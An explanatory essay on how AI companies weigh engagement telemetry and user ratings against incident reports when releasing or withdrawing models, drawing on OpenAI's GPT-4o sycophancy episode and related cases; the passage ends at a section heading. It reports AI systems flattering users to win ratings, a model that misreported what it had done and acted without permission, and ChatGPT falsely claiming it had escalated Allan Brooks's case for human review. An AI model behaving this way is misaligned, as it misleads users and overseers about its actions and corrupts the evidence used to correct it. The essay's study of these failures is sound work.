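# How AI companies weigh usage data against incident reports when releasing or withdrawing a model

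## How an AI release reaches users and where the decisions fall

When an AI company has trained a new language model, or a new version of an old one, it rarely gives it to every customer on the same day. Staff test the candidate first, then a small share of users gets it, then larger groups, and at each step people at the company decide whether to go on, wait or turn back. Companies do this for headline products and also for the quieter updates that change how a chatbot talks from one month to the next. OpenAI shipped five major updates of personality and helpfulness to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in the model's first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.)

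Once people use a release, the company has two kinds of evidence about it. The first shows how much people use and like the release, and consists of engagement telemetry and user ratings. Engagement telemetry is automatically collected data on how many people use a product, how often and for how long, such as a daily count of people who opened ChatGPT. User ratings are explicit judgements, such as a thumbs-down under an answer. The second kind is incident reports, which are records, from any source, that a release caused or nearly caused harm. One example is a parent's complaint that a chatbot discussed self-harm methods with a child.

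### From candidate to full release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, divides the making of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after deployment. The release decisions fall mostly in the last two. The report also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A company can change a filter or the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) without retraining anything, so it has options short of withdrawing the model.

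The first users are usually the company's own staff, so the first decision can be about their access. In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, says the company then required an initial period of restricted deployment and a set of launch-blocking alignment evaluations before employees could widely use Astra as a coding agent. A finding is launch-blocking if it is enough by itself to stop a release until someone resolves it. Alignment evaluations test, among other things, whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within the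 scope a user has authorised.

The next step is often an A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. If the results satisfy the company, it begins a staged rollout, giving the release to successively larger groups and deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme called Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI staged the model's capabilities as well as access to it, keeping the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

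Other companies divide their users by percentage. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, written for staff who switch the AI model behind one of the software-development platform's features, starts with an internal rollout and gathers all feedback in one place. Selected customers may then opt out, and the new model goes to a rising percentage of users, though the guide also permits a release to everyone at once. A percentage rollout leaves similar users on the old version for comparison. A rollout by customer type lacks this comparison group because organisations in an early-access programme differ from the public that gets the model later. A first week with few reported problems among corporate security teams, for example, is weak evidence about how the model will work for teenagers.

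When something looks wrong, the company can hold the release where it is, patch it, or roll it back. A patch leaves the model in place and adds or adjusts a mitigation, which is any measure that reduces harm from a release. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists several mitigations, including ChatGPT's reminders to take a break during very long sessions, automatic blocking of unsafe answers, and referrals to crisis lines. A rollback replaces the release with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The switch took around 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable, so even a company that runs its model on its own servers cannot count on an instant rollback.

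### OpenAI's four checks in May 2025

OpenAI's May 2025 account describes how an ordinary update was reviewed and which parts of the review could stop a launch. Staff tested many small adjustments to training separately, then combined them into one candidate model and evaluated it for launch. Nobody could see how the adjustments interacted until they were combined. The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

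| Check | What it examined | Power over a launch, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed datasets: mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Weighed in the decision; no stated veto |
| "Vibe checks" | Impressions of experienced model designers after hands-on use | Weighed in the decision; no stated veto |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harms by a malicious user; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Blocking, except that tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress |
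| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Weighed in the decision; no stated veto |

Offline evaluations run without live users, and OpenAI treated them as a proxy for how useful a model would be. The vibe checks were meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The people who did them knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but the company conceded that they also relied on judgement and taste. For its most advanced models, OpenAI's safety evaluations also included tests for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. The A/B test, with "a small number" of users, came only after the safety checks.

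A failed safety evaluation could block a release, but these evaluations mainly tested what a malicious person could get out of the model. Much of what could hurt a well-meaning person, such as flattery or a confident falsehood, was left to other checks, which decision-makers had to weigh against one another. OpenAI described its review of general behaviour as less robust and less formal than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. In April 2025, this allowed decision-makers to give good A/B results more weight than the unease of some expert testers.

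One reason hands-on testing loses to usage data is that a vague concern is hard to defend in a meeting against a chart. The newsletter Interconnects, writing about the GPT-4o episode, notes that odd models are common in AI development and that testers often can't tell exactly what is wrong. It also says OpenAI's A/B tests measured "engagement time", where OpenAI wrote "usage patterns". That phrase could cover time spent, frequency of use or the share of people who come back, and OpenAI's May 2025 account doesn't specify which of these counted, or for how much.

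OpenAI promised to start blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary. For some releases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

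A case from September 2026 suggests that the promise on deception had some effect. Pearl (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release because it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. The model had improved on laziness, its predecessors' habit of giving up when a task got difficult, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In May 2025, a poor result on deception would mostly have been used to track progress.

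This was still an easier decision than a withdrawal, because OpenAI stopped the model before general release, when it had no public following to disappoint. The account comes at least partly from one of the company's own executives.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

Staged rollouts are an old practice in software. An engineer sends perhaps one per cent of traffic to the new version, watches error rates and response times for half an hour, and then proceeds or reverts. Pan (2026), an engineer who writes about AI products, argues that this works because faulty code usually causes visible errors or delays, whereas a language model can give subtly wrong advice without triggering a server error or slowing down. Ordinary programs also have bugs that cause neither, so Pan overstates the contrast, but engineers who monitor only crashes and delays will still miss faults in what a model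 tells people.

An update to a chatbot's general model can also change its manner in every kind of conversation at once, whether someone wants a spreadsheet formula or is wondering aloud about stopping their medication, whereas a new payment page in a shopping app leaves the search box alone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all. Testers can't try every use that so many people will find. OpenAI admitted that before the spring of 2025 it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

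Harm may also build up slowly over a conversation in which no single answer looks alarming. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages offer an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test made of single questions would record the correct first answer and miss the later one. Telemetry is even worse at detecting this kind of harm, because it counts a long, harmful conversation as heavy use.

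OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the danger can even be spread over separate conversations that are each innocuous alone. The company responded with what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. With the updates of May 2026, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in test cases about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases about harm to others. These are relative gains on OpenAI's own deliberately difficult tests. The company did not give the underlying rates, so the figures show that the problem can be reduced but not how much of it remains.

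A company can roll back a model only if it has kept control of it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its behaviour, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch usage, limit it, cut off abusers, update safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else downloads. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. For this reason, the paper argues against open weights, but only for the most capable models, and it acknowledges that open weights allow private use, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. Bengio and colleagues also treat the release of weights as irreversible, because a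 developer can publish a corrected version but cannot roll back existing copies or ensure that users adopt the fix.

Developers can still stage the release of an open-weight model if they do so before publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a range of intermediate steps between closed access and open weights, such as access for vetted researchers only, with developers monitoring uptake at each one. Publishing the weights is the last step, and it is more consequential than any expansion of a hosted service because the developer can no longer recall the model and loses access to most of the usage data that might have revealed a need to.

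### Two kinds of evidence at two speeds

The central problem for a hosted model is that usage data arrive within days and in millions of records, while incident reports are few, late and disputed. OpenAI has not said how many people its "small" A/B tests include, but one per cent of 500 million weekly users would be five million people, all of whom generate data by using the product. An incident report requires somebody to notice a harm, connect it with the chatbot and tell someone. The company must then find the conversation and judge whether the model contributed, and the person harmed may well disagree with its judgement. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may never report it, and may even have given the answer a thumbs-up. Dangerous conversations are also much rarer than the hundreds of millions of safe ones that OpenAI counts each day, so a small test can easily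 miss them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A company faces a version of this dilemma in the first week of every release, when it has detailed usage data but almost no incident reports and must decide whether to give the model to more users. So few reports at that stage could mean either that the release is harmless or that its harms have yet to surface.

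## What usage metrics and user ratings measure

In the first days after a release, a company can track six measures of how people use and rate the model: how many users are active each day or week, what share of them come back, how long their sessions last, how much time they spend in total, which answers they rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and which of two answers they choose. None of these directly measures whether the model is doing people good, and each can mislead in a different way.

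### Active users and return rates

Analysts count daily active users by adding up the different accounts that appear in a day's server logs, which record the account and time of each visit. Weekly and monthly counts use a longer window. These counts are a proxy for reach. Because each account counts once a day, a person who talks to a chatbot for five hours adds no more to the daily total than a person who asks for a recipe. A company that pursues daily users therefore gains nothing directly from the five-hour conversation, but it also can't detect that conversation from the count.

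Companies decide who counts as an "active" user, and outsiders can rarely check the figures. Social Media Today reports that SpaceX's 2026 filing for its stock-market listing listed about 550 million users for the social network X, although X had repeatedly claimed 600 million a month over the previous two years. The filing gives Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about 117 million monthly users. Social Media Today treats this as around 21% of X's users, but Grok also has its own app, so some of the 117 million may never open X.

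The number of daily users can also grow without any new users. Over a week, the average number of daily users equals the number of weekly users times the average number of days each is active, divided by seven. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If each was active three days a week (an invented figure), the daily average would be about 343 million. Raising three days to 3.15 would increase that average by 5%, so OpenAI could meet its October 2025 goal of a 5% increase in daily users by getting existing users to return more often.

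The return rate measures habit more directly. It is the share of people using a product on one day who come back the next day, or within a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company came to watch this number. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The step was controversial. Until then OpenAI's researchers had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked Turley why it would matter if anyone used the product.

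By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched that month stood out in its A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. So the "usage patterns" in OpenAI's own account of the test seem to have included the daily return rate.

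In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. A spokesperson described the aim to the Times as "healthy engagement". The argument has considerable merit. People can easily stop using a chatbot, and if programmers abandon a coding assistant the week after an update, the most likely explanation is that the update made it worse. Return rates also reflect what people do, which makes them harder to explain away than an expert's taste.

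People return to a model for reasons other than usefulness. One of OpenAI's examples of good use is a person who wants to understand lab results. A model that explains the results clearly and sends the person to a doctor with the right questions may get only one visit, while a model that soothes the worry without settling it may get a visit every evening and so have a higher return rate.

The published figures on Grok are ambiguous in the same way. Apptopia, a company that sells estimates of app usage, puts Grok's churn in the United States (the share of users who stop using it) at 45% in the second quarter of 2025 and 36% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, daily use among the heaviest tenth of users rose from roughly 58 minutes to nearly two hours. Apptopia interprets this as success, with casual users becoming committed ones, but growing dependence would produce the same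 numbers. Churn figures also don't distinguish a user who got bored from one whose family took the phone away.

### Time spent and "user active seconds"

Software measures session length from the first action to the last, usually treating a long enough pause as the end. It's a proxy for how absorbing a product is, which may be close to what the company behind a video app wants to know. For an assistant, longer isn't necessarily better, because a long session can be a productive afternoon of programming or an hour spent trying to get the chatbot to fix its own mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and an agent that books an appointment in the background leaves hardly any session to measure.

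The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in xAI meetings as a fine-grained measure of how long people spent with the product. X had already publicised a similar figure, "user seconds", which Fortune (2024) criticised as vague. It was unclear how X measured the seconds or whether it added them up across all users. Rival networks published nothing comparable, and a seven-day average taken over the holidays would include time when people were at home with their phones.

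If a company adds up seconds across its users, the total combines the number of users, how often each one comes, and how long each visit lasts. It also weights people by the time they spend, so it depends more on the heaviest users than the other usage metrics here do. Someone who spends two hours a day contributes 7,200 seconds, as much as 24 people who spend five minutes each. If an update drove away 20 of those light users but led one heavy user to stay two hours longer, the total would still rise.

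### Thumbs and side-by-side choices

Unlike visit counts, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a user's opinion of a particular answer. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, since people seldom bother to reject an answer that served them well. If thumbs-downs cluster on one topic, such as tax forms, engineers know where to look for problems.

A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because it records whether the user liked the answer at that moment, before anyone has acted on it. Users also choose whether to rate an answer, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Users who ask about something unfamiliar often can't tell whether the answer is right, so they judge whether it sounds right. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

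In a side-by-side comparison, the company shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. This removes some of the noise in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the same person judges both answers in the same mood. From many such choices, the company calculates a model's "win rate", the share of comparisons in which users preferred its answer. The win rate is relative, so it doesn't show whether either answer was good. It also relies on users' first reading of the answers, so it can't capture how the preferred style affects someone over several weeks.

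Researchers knew about the bias towards agreeable answers well before 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The researchers examined preference models, which learn to predict which answer a person would choose. Companies train chatbots on these predictions. The models often scored a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above an accurate one that contradicted it.

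### Ratings as training reward and as launch evidence

OpenAI uses ratings twice. They help to train the model, and then they help to decide whether the trained model is fit to launch.

In the last stages of training, OpenAI has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores each with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each one shapes the model's behaviour. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

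A small calculation with invented numbers shows how adding user approval to the reward can train a model to flatter. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of a quality score and a user-approval score, and flattery lowers the quality score by 0.2 and raises the approval score by 0.3. With weights of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on approval, flattery reduces the total by 0.14 through quality and adds 0.09 through approval, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the reduction is 0.10 and the addition is 0.15, so training encourages it. Developers can therefore encourage flattery without intending to, by adding a signal that looks useful by itself but tips the total reward in favor of flattery.

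User approval was part of GPT-4o's training long before that update. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The article, which Low (2025) reposts in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, draws on unnamed people involved in the training. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. One of those people said that once a model has learned to copy users' preferences, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

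Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this training showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put one question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. Daily active users also rose. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, but OpenAI has not published a figure. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

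These results may mean that LUPO made the model better at ordinary tasks, since people who want help with an email care about clarity, speed and tone, which a science test doesn't measure. LUPO may also have made the model better at pleasing people. Results from LM Arena and OpenAI's own A/B tests can't separate the two effects, because both are based on which response people choose side by side, and the model had learned to produce the kind of response people choose.

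Testing on new users guards against the risk that a model has picked up the quirks of the particular people whose ratings trained it, but not against a bias that nearly everyone shares. If most people like flattery, the people in the A/B test will like it as much as the original raters did, and a larger test will only measure their approval more precisely. To catch such a bias, the company needs a test whose score was not part of the training reward, such as questions on which the model should disagree with the user. When OpenAI launched the April 2025 update, its deployment tests did not include an evaluation of sycophancy.

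OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances feedback against expert review and extensive testing. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The two positions are compatible, since a company can make better use of user feedback without giving it more weight. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is doing so, because it doesn't publish how much weight it gives that feedback.

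*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for a model's exploiting social cues, such as flattery or mirroring the user, to raise its ratings. It cites a 2024 paper by Williams and co-authors as emerging evidence of this behavior. A model could in principle do this only with the few users on whom it works. That would make a release decision harder than if the model flattered everyone, because the other users would get ordinary answers and give ordinary ratings, and the average rating would look fine.

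### Experiments on the preference for sycophantic answers

All this assumes that people prefer sycophantic answers, even when the answers serve them badly. In the best test so far, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. They first found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Given posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer asked whether they had behaved badly and the community judged that they had, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

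In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how each person was randomly assigned one of two GPT-4o chatbots. One had standing instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

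| Outcome, sycophantic compared with critical replies | Imagined disputes | Live chat about a real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% to 15% higher across all three experiments | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher in the first experiment | 13% higher |

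Sycophantic replies also raised trust in the model by 6% to 9%. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies therefore left people less willing to repair a relationship, yet they would have scored higher in an A/B test on ratings and probably on return rate.

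Two further results bear on possible fixes. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some people a warm, chatty reply and others a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so removing emojis and exclamation marks is unlikely to be enough. In another experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

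The experiments have a real weakness as evidence about release decisions. They compared agreement with outright disapproval and included no balanced reply of the kind a good adviser would give. Cheng and colleagues give a fair reason for this, that participants often took neutral replies as agreement, but the experiments still don't show how a tactful and honest model would have scored against the flattering one. The gap in ratings might be much smaller. All participants were in the United States, and after a single session they reported only whether they would come back. Because the replies were assigned at random, the design does establish that the difference in ratings came from the replies and not from the sort of person who seeks out flattery.

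### The heaviest users

OpenAI has also studied what accompanies heavy use. In late 2024 its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab on the study by Phang and colleagues. In one part, they ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional cues, such as pet names or pleas for support, and collected 4,076 survey responses. Very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode gave 1,743 of the responses, and a random sample of voice mode users gave the other 2,333. In the other part, they recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

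By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Those in the top usage deciles did worst, with statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence on ChatGPT. At equal usage time, each of the two voice modes was associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, though much of this advantage disappeared at long durations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries omit this difference when they write that voice mode had no effect.

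The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so these results don't prove that heavy use harms people. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation may have led to some of the heavier use. It can't explain the whole link, because longer use still predicted less socialising at the end after the researchers allowed for where each person had started. But a break-up or the loss of a job that month could easily have caused both heavier use and less socialising. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialising was −0.22, which means that usage accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. More than half of the recruits didn't finish, the outcomes were self-reported, and no group went without a chatbot for comparison, so even the small average fall in loneliness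 may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

A product scores best on time spent, and to a lesser degree on return rate, when people use it heavily. But in this trial the heaviest users were, on average, the ones doing worst, whatever the reason. A company that sees usage rise after an update therefore can't assume that the increase comes from its most satisfied customers.

Phang and colleagues also found that emotional use is very unevenly spread. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The paper warns that platform-wide averages may not reveal effects on such a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that an update raised this share to 0.10%,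 and that the A/B test put 100,000 people on each version. About 70 people on the old version would show such signs, compared with about 100 on the new one. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, so staff who were counting these conversations would have a fair chance of noticing it. But even if all 30 extra people went from never returning to returning every day, the daily return rate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points, and a rise would normally be taken as a good result.

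## How incident reports become evidence

To learn about those 30 people, a company needs reports of what happened to them. Staff then have to judge how serious each case is, work out which version of the model the person was using, and compare the number of cases with the number of users. Cases drop out at every step, and the work is slow. At OpenAI in 2025, about seven months passed between the first odd emails and a published rate.

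### Who notices and who tells the company

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that this got the behaviour "on our radar".

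These emails were unusual incident reports because their writers were delighted. People with delusions rarely recognise them as delusions, and a support desk that sorted its mail by tone could easily have filed these messages as compliments.

OpenAI's investigations team was already looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its staff had expertise suited to its existing targets. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator on the team, had earlier co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, according to OpenAI (2026). All three targets are forms of user misconduct, so searching for them will not identify a man who believes he has overturned physics but has broken no rule.

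Relatives sometimes report what the user can't. In March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports seven complaints to the agency about chatbots causing or amplifying delusions and paranoia. OpenAI later estimated that 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures aren't directly comparable because the agency serves one country and people can show these signs for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. But if ChatGPT had made matters worse for only one in a thousand of those people, that would be 560 people a week.

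Some warnings never reach anyone who could report them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Before her death, only the company that ran the chatbot had a record of what she had told it.

Employees may also have evidence, sometimes before anyone has complained. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In March 2025, the month of the emails, OpenAI and MIT published their findings on heavy users, and safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees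 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The suggestion was not adopted for months. The criticism of the study was reasonable, but a reminder to take a break takes little effort to add, and a company can reasonably adopt one on weaker evidence than it would want before withdrawing a model.

Reporters and outside researchers find cases that companies have missed or kept to themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Louie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many of whom they found through a support group or press coverage. Researchers can use such a sample to study how conversations go wrong, but not to estimate how often they do. Outsiders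 can also test a safeguard without waiting for someone to be harmed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports on one such test. With a public product, outsiders can also estimate totals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated 3 million images in 11 days by extrapolating from a sample.

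Lawsuits can reveal whole conversations, but they come late. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The company acknowledged only after they sued that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

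### The report that Allan Brooks tried to file

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. After about three weeks, he stopped believing this, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, later read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Adler's findings.

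When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI immediately. Later it said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false, as ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or detect whether an automatic system had flagged anything. But it was so insistent that Adler, who knew how these systems worked, asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained the ability since he left. The company confirmed that it hadn't.

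A false confirmation like this damages incident data more than having no report button would, because a user who thinks he has already reported a problem has little reason to report it again. Brooks was unusually persistent and also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, telling them that ChatGPT "had a severe psychological impact on me" and including excerpts. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the replies grew more generic and included advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. According to Adler, support never passed the case to the Trust & Safety team.

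Adler also ran the transcript through a set of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, in this case by whether a reply shows a certain behaviour. OpenAI had built these classifiers with MIT and made them public earlier that year. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler concluded that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem but had left the signal "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

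Adler is right that the company could have looked, but it's less clear that an alarm built on these classifiers would have worked. He applied them to a conversation he already knew had gone badly, and the percentages mean little without the same figures for ordinary chats. A cheerful exchange about someone's first novel might also score high for agreement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

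### Sorting cases by severity

Triage determines which reports get read first and who reads them. OpenAI handles different dangers separately. In August 2025, it explained that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, the conversation goes to a small team that can ban accounts. Software compares uploads with lists of known child abuse material. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, automated systems and trained reviewers look for signs of serious self-harm and may alert the parent, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative for the company to notify.

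All these routes lead to an action concerning a person, whether a ban, an alert or a referral. That may be exactly what the emergency requires, but the people responsible for the next release won't learn from the action alone that the model contributed. If reviewers close a case once they have banned the user, the company learns nothing about the model.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much can depend on the final decision about a warning. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in the British Columbia town. OpenAI explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken its usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. The company shut the account down. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI PR team overrode safety concerns before Canada mass shooting, suits allege*,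 describes 20 complaints that students, teachers and a principal filed in September 2026. The complaints allege that OpenAI's public relations team overrode recommendations from safety staff. If the allegation is true, detection and review both worked, and the warning failed for a reason unrelated to its quality. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that such cases show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats.

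OpenAI seems to have had few people to read users' chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One former worker, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Her remark also points to the best argument against reading more conversations. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and many would be appalled to learn that a stranger had seen them. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people were already reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Smith (2025) reports that Altman has said conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, and has complained that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand them over.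 A company that reads more will find more harm, but some users may respond by hiding it. Asking for consent avoids the intrusion but would leave out many people who are too unwell or suspicious to agree.

Software can do part of the reading. OpenAI reports that its safety summaries of earlier warning signs averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 of its own evaluations. Summaries of that quality could help a reviewer choose which conversation to read first, but the reviewer would still have to read it to establish what happened.

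### Which version, and was it the cause?

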